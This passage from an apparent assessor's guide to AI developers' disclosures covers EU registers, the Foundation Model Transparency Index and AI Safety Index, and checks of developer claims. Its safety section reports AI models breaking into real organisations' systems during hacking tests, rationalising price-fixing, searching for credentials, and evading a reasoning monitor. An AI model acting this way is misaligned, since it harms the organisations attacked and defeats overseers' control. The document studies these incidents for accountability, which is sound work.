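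A duty to publish doesn't necessarily solve this quickly. The British government made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form for describing algorithmic tools, mandatory for central departments in February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. Both registers have had time to grow since, so these figures indicate how registers start rather than how large they are now. The EU database may do better because the AI Act is enforced with fines, but an assessor should be wary of any count from its first year.

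Since September 2023, large online platforms have had to submit a record to the EU's Digital Services Act database each time they remove or restrict content, including whether they used automation. Each record covers a single decision, so the database measures activity, which the AI database will not. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues analysed the first 100 days for the eight largest social media platforms and found 353 million records, about 3.5 million a day.

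The records were numerous, but when Trujillo's team compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports, a substantial share of the data was inconsistent. X had the most inconsistencies. The platforms had only partly followed the database's structure, some of which didn't suit what they needed to report. The team could find the mistakes because the transparency reports covered the same events. An assessor who uses the AI database will also need a second source, such as public procurement notices.

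### What to prepare before each date

| Date | Save or write down beforehand | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 (New York and Illinois) | Each large developer's current framework, and a list of the companies that seem to be covered | Whether the frameworks became more detailed; which companies are on New York's list |
| 2 December 2027 (EU database) | A list of AI systems known to be in use in one field and one country | How many of them are in the database |
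| 1 January 2028 (Illinois audits) | The commitments in each framework that outsiders can't check | Which of them the audit reports address |

With copies of the frameworks from December, an assessor can tell whether the New York law made them more informative.

The list for the EU database should come from other sources, such as procurement notices, vendors' customer lists and existing national registers. An assessor who lists 50 systems that should be registered and finds 30 of them in the database would estimate its coverage at 60%. If the 50 are a random sample of the systems in that field, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

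The same list can give a rough estimate of the total. If the database has 400 entries for that field, and those are 60% of all the systems, the total is 400 / 0.6, or about 667. This estimate is probably too low, because well-known systems are more likely both to be on the assessor's list and to be registered, so the list overstates the coverage. Before starting, the assessor should also remove systems that don't have to be registered yet, since they would make the coverage look too low.

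Some gaps can only be filled by asking. DIGIT's rulemaking is the best opening in New York, because the office can require developers to publish more without a new law. An assessor could ask it for:

- a list of each registered developer's frontier models, including whether each one exceeded the computing threshold
- links to every framework and release report, with dated copies of earlier versions
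- a public summary after each critical safety incident, once disclosure is safe

In Europe the Act itself sets the fields, so it is more realistic to ask providers and the public bodies that use the systems for information. The most useful things to ask for are the general-purpose model and version inside a system, the dates its use began and ended, how many people it affects each year, and how often staff overturn its decisions. A provider that considers exact numbers sensitive could give a range, but the range should span no more than a factor of ten, because the wider ranges in the EU's training-data summaries reveal little.

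## Using published scores to compare developers

A release report can run to more than 200 pages, and companies organise theirs in different ways. An index makes these reports easier to compare. Its compilers ask the same questions about every company and record a short answer to each, usually yes, no or a grade. An assessor who wants to know which companies name their outside evaluators can then read one row of a table instead of a dozen system cards.

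Compilers also combine the answers into a total score, which usually gets more attention than the individual answers but is much less useful. Two well-known indices rank the same companies differently, and a company's rank can depend on the weight given to a few questions.

### Disclosure, quality and truth

An index may measure whether a company discloses a practice, whether that practice is good, or whether the disclosure is true. Outside testing shows that these measures can give different results.

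| What the index measures | Question about outside testing | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Does the company name the testers? | Readers know whom to ask |
| Quality | Were the testers independent, with enough time and access? | The arrangement was sound, if the company described it accurately |
| Truth | Did the testing happen as described? | The company's account is reliable |

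A company that gave a named tester two days with a heavily restricted model could get full marks for disclosure and very low marks for quality.

Most published scores measure disclosure, quality or a mixture of the two. The AI Accountability Lab's grades for training-data summaries mostly measure disclosure, while the 65-criteria framework scores measure the quality of written commitments. Testing whether a company's statement is true takes evidence from outside the company, which people who compile scores seldom have. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) acknowledges that it cannot verify individual companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

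### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as usage and monitoring. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough, whatever the disclosure reveals. It can even earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it.

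The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven submitted reports on themselves. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team compiled reports from public sources with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers. This is good agreement, since random scoring at the same overall rate would produce matching answers about half the time.

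Each company then had a week to respond to its scores, and long email exchanges and meetings often followed. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators. The average score rose by 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. This process corrects mistakes and gets new information published, but it also favours companies that can spare staff to take part.

The index's final mean score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, and all three sell mainly to other businesses. xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which matters to anyone who relies on benchmark scores.

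The mean score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Its sharp fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote the index that year, keeping only nine indicators unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55. The set of companies also changed, and fewer took part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% to 30%.

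Six companies appear in all three editions. All six scored lower in 2025 than in 2024, but their average was still about 7 points higher than in 2023. Meta and OpenAI went from the top two places among the six to the bottom two.

Individual answers are better evidence of a decline in disclosure than total scores, because an assessor can cite a changed answer without deciding whether the totals are comparable. For example, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data.

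The comparison of companies that signed the EU's code of practice with those that didn't also depends heavily on how single companies are treated. Signatories averaged 45.0 and non-signatories 33.8, a gap of 11.2 points. Without IBM, the gap is about 4 points. The researchers counted xAI as a signatory, although it signed only one chapter. If xAI is counted as a non-signatory, the gap grows to about 19 points.

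The gap also can't show that signing the code makes a company more open. The code came out while the researchers were already at work, and Wan and colleagues believe it had not influenced the scores. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, helped write the code.

The 2025 edition came out on 9 December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and no 2026 edition seems to have followed by early December 2026. The paper reporting the 2025 scores has since appeared in a journal, so a citation to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) refers to the same scores. The scores cover Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, all of which now have successors.

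### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June. Staff collected public documents, news reports and results from outside safety benchmarks, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

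Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. A company's domain score is the average of the experts' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F |
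| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.47) |

Of the other four companies, Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87) got a D-, while xAI (0.65) and Mistral (0.33) failed.

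Letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C with a score of 2.28, only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+. The full report even lists that score as a C+ in one place. The compilers had also added one expert and two indicators, on major incidents and military use. The lower grade is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's practices got worse.

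The index's most important finding for readers of frameworks is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have retreated from pause commitments. Besides Anthropic's revision, the experts noted that OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

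Anthropic still got the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-. The grade is defensible because the experts also judged its framework the most detailed, but someone who saw only the grade would not learn about the retreat. An assessor can check that finding without trusting the graders by comparing the old and new frameworks.

### Why Google and OpenAI change places

The next table ranks five companies on both indices. The last column shows each company's points on 17 of the Transparency Index's indicators: five on risks, five on safeguards built into the model and seven on monitoring after release.

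| Company | Transparency Index 2025 | Rank | Safety Index, July 2026 | Rank | Points on the 17 risk-related indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.66 | 1 | 11 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.01 | 3 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.28 | 2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 0.47 | 5 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.32 | 4 | 3 |

Google and OpenAI swap places between the two indices, and so do DeepSeek and Meta.

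In the Transparency Index, Google and OpenAI received the same score on 78 of the 100 indicators. Of the other 22, Google earned 14 and OpenAI eight. Google's 14 included points for naming its computing provider, disclosing that it gives credits to outside researchers, and listing the protocols its model supports for AI agents. Google also scored higher on disclosing where its training data came from. OpenAI's eight included points for reporting its risk evaluations at release, naming the outside parties it had hired to evaluate risk, linking its safeguards to particular risks, and publishing evidence of how well those safeguards worked.

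OpenAI's extra points are more useful to someone assessing catastrophic risk, but they count the same as Google's. Suppose each of the 17 risk-related indicators were worth *w* points and the other 83 were still worth one:

- Google = 35 + 6*w*
- OpenAI = 23 + 12*w*

With equal weights (*w* = 1), Google leads OpenAI 41 to 35. The two tie at *w* = 2, with 47 points each, and OpenAI leads at higher weights. DeepSeek and Meta also tie at *w* = 2, since DeepSeek scores 30 + 2*w* and Meta scores 28 + 3*w*. Anthropic stays ahead of OpenAI until *w* = 12. So for any weight between 2 and 12, the Transparency Index ranks all five companies in the same order as the Safety Index.

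Information sharing, the Safety Index domain most like the Transparency Index, makes up only a sixth of the overall Safety Index score, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B- for it. OpenAI leads mainly because it scored one grade step higher in frameworks, existential safety and governance. Google DeepMind didn't get a higher letter grade than OpenAI in any domain, so changing the domain weights would be unlikely to reverse their order.

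The experts criticised Google DeepMind because it was unclear who could stop a release, and OpenAI because its leaders could overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Someone who thought OpenAI's problem was worse might have graded the two companies the other way round.

Weights are enough to explain the disagreement, but timing may also explain some of it, because about a year separates the models in the Transparency Index from the evidence in the Safety Index.

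### Objections and the compilers' replies

The example supports the complaint that weights are arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason why a list of distribution channels should count as much as a risk evaluation. Anyone can at least change the equal weights, because Wan and colleagues publish the answers behind the totals. The Future of Life Institute says its flexible weights let experts emphasise what they consider most important, and accepts that this makes the grades less consistent. It keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot recalculate the result or see how much the experts disagreed.

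The choice of questions can affect a score as much as the weights given to them. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes a transparency score based on 21 questions about documentation under the EU AI Act. Across 39 models, the mean was 64% of the maximum. Eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft tied for third place with 31 of 42 points. All eight have downloadable model weights, so they are different models from most of those in the Transparency Index. Still, a reader who saw only this score might conclude that the four companies were equally open.

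An index may also reward companies for writing more. To address this, the 2025 Transparency Index made some indicators stricter. A vague description of a model's abilities could previously earn a point, but companies now have to list the abilities they specifically trained for. Scores still depend heavily on effort. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, against 25 for those whose reports the researchers compiled. Some of that gap probably reflects real differences in transparency. On six indicators that depend on something already public, such as a change log, the averages were 4.6 and 3.5 points, a much smaller difference in the same direction.

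Graders' own views are a bigger concern for the Safety Index. One of its experts, Sneha Revanur, heads Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, so a company could lose credit for disagreeing with that policy. The institute replies that it chose experts without conflicts of interest and grades against absolute standards, though it acknowledges that the experts' backgrounds shape their judgements. Averaging seven experts' grades limits any one expert's influence, but it does not limit the effect of an opinion that most of them share.

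The Transparency Index also has possible conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025 and left the project, and the Stanford centre that hosts it has partnerships with Google and IBM. The researchers disclose both facts and state that neither affected the scores. Readers can test that claim more easily than they could for the Safety Index, because each point in the Transparency Index depends on a published yes-or-no rule.

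Developers may also tailor what they publish to the indicators. The Transparency Index gave companies sample answers in 2025, and IBM copied their format in almost all of its answers. The index's compilers openly want to change what companies publish, and if a company discloses its energy use to gain a point, the public still learns the figure. Tailoring is a bigger problem for the Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", including publishing a full safety framework, but a company could publish one to get a better grade and then ignore it.

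### Using the answers instead of the totals

An assessor should use the relevant individual answers from an index after rechecking them, and should not cite the total as a measure of safety. IBM's 95 and Anthropic's 46 show that IBM disclosed more about its model in 2025, but they don't show which company's model was more dangerous. A grade in the Safety Index applies to a company, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

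An assessor who wants to know which companies publish risk evaluations when they release a model can start with the 2025 Transparency Index, which gave AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI the point for this. The assessor should then read the disclosures behind those answers in the company reports, collected on Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), before checking each company's latest system card. Google did not get the point for Gemini 2.5, but the answer may now be different because SB 53 has since begun to require large frontier developers to publish such results.

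A "no" needs more checking than a "yes", because the compilers may have missed something. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, the AI agent found relevant information that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on an average of eight. The final reports combined both searches but may still have missed some information.

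The evidence sheets that the institute gave its experts for the Safety Index are more useful than the grades. They include survey answers that may not appear in a company's mandated documents. For example, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The answer earns credit for disclosure but also reveals a weakness, and a single grade would not show the two separately.

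An assessor who uses both indices should also trace each answer to its original source. If both compilers relied on the same sentence in a system card, their matching answers count as only one piece of evidence from the developer.

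## Checking developers' statements against independent evidence

People who compile indices mostly have to trust what developers write. An assessor can sometimes do better by comparing a developer's statements with evidence the developer didn't control. This works fairly well for claims about a model's capabilities but badly for claims about its training data. Assessors can often check claims about a model's behavior only after something has gone wrong.

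### How to check a statement

1. Copy out one statement that could turn out to be false. If a sentence makes two claims, separate them.
2. Look for evidence that the developer didn't produce, such as an outside test, a court record, a journalist's interviews or a website's own logs.
3. Compare the model version, the dates and the test conditions. Evidence about last year's model can't confirm a statement about this year's.
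4. Find out who paid for the evidence, who gave access to the model or data, and who approved the text.
5. Mark the statement confirmed, contradicted or untested. "Untested" includes cases where there is some evidence but not enough to settle the matter.

Independence is a matter of degree. The table runs from the least independent kind of evidence to the most.

| Kind of evidence | How it depends on the developer |
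|---|---|
| A company's analysis of its own incident | The company did the work and wrote the text |
| An outside tester's findings, quoted in a system card | The company chose what to quote |
| A government institute's own report on an unreleased model | The company granted access and chose the version |
| A review of public test scores | Some of the scores may come from developers |
| A website's server logs | The company has no control over them |

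A source can be independent of the developer and still have an interest in the outcome. Reddit controls its own server logs, for example, but it is suing Anthropic for damages.

If an outside tester has published a report, the assessor should read it instead of the developer's summary. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publishing it, so that the card's account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, matched the latest version of the group's report.

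### Training data: a lawsuit is not a finding

In its training-data summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that its crawler, ClaudeBot, respects robots.txt files "where appropriate". Websites use these files to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. In a lawsuit, Reddit accuses Anthropic of bypassing them, along with limits on how often a visitor can request pages, according to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*. Reddit filed the suit on 4 June 2025 and also alleged that Anthropic had trained Claude on Reddit data since December 2021, according to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*.

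In March 2026 a federal judge sent Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic back to a state court. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) explains that her order decided only where the case belongs. The order's statements about the facts rest on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer. These statements include "the Court finds that Anthropic and Reddit are contractually bound", which a reader could easily mistake for a verdict. An assessor can therefore cite the order as evidence that the lawsuit is continuing, but not that Anthropic broke Reddit's rules.

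The dates don't match well either. Claude Opus 5 came out in July 2026, 13 months after Reddit sued, so the original complaint can only be about earlier models. The EU summaries for those models aren't due until August 2027. The summary for Opus 5 lists March 2024 as the start of crawling, so its crawling period overlaps with the period in the complaint by about 15 months.

Anthropic's summary also doesn't mention Reddit. Anthropic listed none of the domains it scraped, so the omission doesn't imply that it didn't scrape Reddit, and Reddit can't use it to show that the summary is false. The AI Accountability Lab similarly found that none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries it had collected by 7 August 2026.

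Anthropic's own research may be better evidence than the accusation. According to the lawsuit, as reported by The Decoder, Anthropic had publicly acknowledged using Reddit data in past research and had listed more than 40 of the site's forums as "high-quality" sources. An assessor can quote that research directly, though it would show only that Anthropic once used such data, not that it did so for Opus 5.

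A final judgment might not establish what was in a particular model's training data. Reddit's five claims concern matters such as breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition, and a court could decide them without ruling on that question. Any internal documents made public during the case could be more informative than the judgment.

Crawler behavior is one of the few subjects in a training-data summary that outsiders can test. A website owner who bars ClaudeBot from certain pages can search the site's logs for visits to them. Rijo reports that a judge cited 100,000 alleged bot visits to Reddit. But other crawlers can use ClaudeBot's name, and the phrase "where appropriate" allows exceptions.

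The second example concerns illegal images. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes "filtering, keyword-based rules and model-based classifiers" for removing content that may be illegal, but doesn't mention child sexual abuse material. The AI Accountability Lab pointed this out on 7 August. Five days later the company, by then renamed SpacexAI, published an updated version under the same title (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6. The company expanded several other fields, for instance by naming the social network X as a source and describing how it decides whether to exclude websites known for piracy. It changed only its own name in the passage on illegal content.

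There is a good deal of outside evidence on the subject, but none of it tests the statement:

- **A lawsuit.** An abuse survivor sued in a federal court in California in late August, according to AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). She accuses xAI both of generating new images of her and of taking images of her abuse into its datasets, according to Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*. CyberScoop reports that, according to the complaint, her images have well-known hash values, which make copies easier to recognise. These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them.
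- **Interviews with workers.** Some xAI workers had come across AI-generated abuse material in their work, as reported in Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content*. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot linked to sexually explicit* adds that staff had instructions to flag such material so that the company could keep it out of future training. This is some support for xAI's claim that it screens its data, but it doesn't show how well the screening works.
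- **A watchdog's findings.** In January 2026, analysts found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, according to Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026). This is serious evidence about what Grok could produce. It says little about the training data, because an image model can combine things it learned from lawful pictures.

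xAI's general statement about screening is therefore untested. It has made no statement about abuse images in the summary, so there is nothing to confirm or contradict. An assessor can still report the omission, along with the fact that the company left it in place when it revised the document.

Only someone with access to the datasets could settle most of these questions. Maynard points out that no outside source confirms even a "no" in a company's summary. An assessor who finds strong evidence against a summary can still send that evidence to the European Commission. The Commission can act on complaints and on "qualified alerts" from its scientific panel, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

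### Capability: two claims in one sentence

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it wrote that AI models had become strikingly good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them, and that the new model was "a leap in these cyber skills". The evidence for these two claims differs, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, considers them separately.

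Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of how well models exploit flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap slightly, so Mythos Preview's lead over the trend is more certain than the size of its lead over GPT-5.5. An assessor can mark this claim as confirmed.

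The claim about finding flaws is harder to judge. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to secure their software, so some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than from the model being better at finding flaws.

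Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, one of the most heavily audited software libraries, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding problems than those tools. But a library searched so thoroughly may have few flaws left to find. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, so this claim remains untested.

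Epoch AI draws its own conclusions, but some of its data comes from developers. It names four tests that account for much of Mythos Preview's lead. Anthropic created one of them and outsiders created the other three, so the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on Anthropic.

One of those outsiders was the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the institute's results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

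The same post shows why an assessor has to match evidence to the model version it describes. The institute wrote that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower. Epoch AI later cited an institute result in which the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI explains that there were two versions, an early one from inside Anthropic and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. The institute's first post was probably about the weaker version, so anyone who cited it to show what the partners' model couldn't do would have been wrong.

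The institute is a government body and wrote its own report, but its independence also has limits. According to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, it could test the model at that stage only because Anthropic gave it early access. The institute's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it says it can't tell from these results whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

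The institute's test also gives context for one of OpenAI's scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 73% on the company's Cyber Range, equivalent to 11 of 15 simulated attacks. The institute ran a model it calls GPT-5.4 ten times on its 32-step attack. The model never finished and must have averaged no more than 16 steps, since Opus 4.6 came second.

These results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI allowed 16 tries at each scenario and its scenarios may have been easier. No outsider has reported running them, so the 73% score has no independent confirmation. The institute's result does cast doubt on whether GPT-5.4 could take over most company networks, as a reader might infer from OpenAI's score.

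### Safety: incidents that came to light later

Several disclosures in the summer of 2026 unexpectedly tested what companies had written about their models' behaviour. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which it called an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

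Outside testers noticed other incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. OpenAI has described incidents involving its own models that the institute and Irregular detected in late July.

In an assessment published in September, Anthropic wrote that its earlier system cards had described milder forms of this behaviour. For example, Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business, and Mythos Preview had recklessly searched for users' credentials. Someone who read those cards closely would have known that the models sometimes took reckless steps and found reasons to justify them, but not that a model might attack a real organisation. Anthropic acknowledges that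 its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

A release report can be honest and still leave out something important. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during the kind of cybersecurity tests that it regularly runs before releasing a model. The earliest was in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, so the release report couldn't have included it.

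The company found the fourth case only by extending its search. Its original search of about 141,000 test transcripts had missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe. When a developer reports finding no incidents, an assessor should ask how many records it searched and how.

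Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September it wrote that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It admitted that it should not have relied only on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

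An assessor can mark the July explanation as contradicted and note that the contradiction came from Anthropic itself. Anthropic's new account is more credible than most self-reports because it makes the company look worse. METR, an evaluation organisation, agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. Before relying on METR's findings, an assessor should check whether Anthropic paid for the work or could edit the text.

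In the September assessment, Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated, though other safeguards would have caught it. Monitoring figures in release reports, such as Anthropic's finding of misbehaviour in less than 0.01% of Mythos 5.1's outputs, can include only misbehaviour that the monitoring recognised.

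Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which makes one of its conclusions easier to check. It also recreated the situation in a simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported this improvement itself and is cautious about it, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

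OpenAI may have no release report to compare with the Hugging Face incident, because SB 53 requires one only at release and the models were still in testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). An assessor can still compare three accounts of the incident itself, because two independent research firms published their own findings on the same day as OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*). The evidence on the incident at Irregular is weaker. OpenAI wrote the account, and the outside tester had its own reputation to protect because the cause was a misconfigured test environment.

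### Results

| Statement | Outside evidence | Does it match? | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crawler respects robots.txt "where appropriate" | Reddit's allegations | Earlier models; dates partly overlap | Untested |
| xAI screens its training data for illegal content | A lawsuit, interviews and a watchdog's findings | Not tied to the training data of Grok 4.5 | Untested |
| Mythos Preview was a leap in exploiting flaws | Epoch AI and the AI Security Institute | Yes for Epoch AI; the institute's first test probably used a weaker version | Confirmed |
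| Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws | Epoch AI | Right model, but spending rose too | Untested |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 73% on OpenAI's simulated attacks | AI Security Institute | Different test | Untested |
| Claude models sometimes act recklessly, in fairly mild ways | Incidents that Anthropic disclosed later | Several of the same models | Confirmed for the behaviour; severity understated |
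| Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated | Anthropic's own later analysis | Same incidents | Contradicted by the company |

Seven statements are too few to estimate how often developers are right, especially since only statements with some outside evidence were chosen. They do give an idea of which kinds of statement outsiders can check.

Claims about a released model's abilities are the easiest to check, because outsiders can test the model themselves. To test for dangerous abilities, they usually need a version without safeguards, which only the developer can provide if it keeps the weights private. Outsiders can check whether a named tester took part by asking the tester. They can check the contents of training data only if the datasets are public, as with the Swiss Apertus models, or if a court case makes documents public. They can hardly check claims about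 behaviour in internal tests without the transcripts. They cannot check OpenAI's judgement that a risk is "acceptable", because the term is too vague.

A developer can also decide who tests an unreleased model, which version they get and how long they have. A tester that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, although there is no sign that this influenced the institute's work on Mythos Preview. If the developer chose all the testers, the absence of outside criticism is only weak evidence for the developer's statements.

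### No routine verification under SB 53

California doesn't routinely check these statements. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argues that SB 53 has "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so ARI expects the state to act only in fairly egregious cases. ARI quotes the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which called independent verification "necessary to validate industry claims".

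The events of 2026 mostly support ARI's argument. A watchdog group, not a regulator, first publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. The public learned of Anthropic's four incidents because the company searched its own records and published what it found. A less forthcoming company could have had similar incidents without outsiders knowing.

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company, which had lobbied against the law the year before, proposed requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

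Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost of such rules could create a "moat" protecting established companies from new competitors. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it warned Governor Newsom that early-stage companies often couldn't afford to comply. OpenAI now says its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The concern about new competitors has less force while SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, but it would matter more if legislators lowered that threshold. Kimura also accepts that the protections may be needed, regardless of how they affect OpenAI's position.

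Mandatory monitoring during testing might have revealed Anthropic's January incident months earlier. But the developer would still do the monitoring, and neither proposal Quiroz-Gutierrez describes would let an outsider check the results.

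## Allowing for the uneven coverage of countries

American developers publish most of the mandated documents. An assessor who relies on them to judge AI worldwide will know far more about American models than about Chinese ones, and may mistake this gap in information for a difference in safety.

### Counts by country

The table sorts the AI Accountability Lab's inventory of EU training-data summaries, as it stood on 2 December 2026, by each developer's home country.

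| Home of the developer | Developers with a summary | Summaries found | Share of summaries | Models listed as missing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 50 | 62.5% | 33 |
| European Union | 9 | 16 | 20% | 9 |
| China | 4 | 8 | 10% | 0 |
| Elsewhere or mixed | 4 | 6 | 7.5% | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 80 | 100% | 46 |

The fourth row covers developers in Switzerland, Israel and Canada, and Hugging Face, which has both French and American roots. Of the eight Chinese summaries, four are from ByteDance, two from MiniMax and one each from Tencent and DeepSeek.

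The shares depend on what the assessor counts. Microsoft published 20 of the 50 American summaries, and without them the American share falls to 50% and the Chinese share rises to 13%. If the assessor counts developers instead of documents, 39% are American, 32% are from the EU and 14% are Chinese. The figures also go out of date quickly, so an assessor should recount shortly before publishing. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab found only one Chinese developer with a summary, MiniMax.

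The last column is even more skewed than the others. Dividing the summaries found by the total of found and missing gives 60% for the United States, 64% for the EU and 100% for China. The figure for China is not credible, because the December lists leave out several Chinese companies. In August the lab named seven that had recently released models for which it could find no summary. DeepSeek and Tencent have since published one, but Moonshot, Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei appear on neither list. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, is also absent from both. If each of these six companies owed one summary, China's share would be 8 / 14, or 57%. If each owed three, it would be 8 / 26, or 31%.

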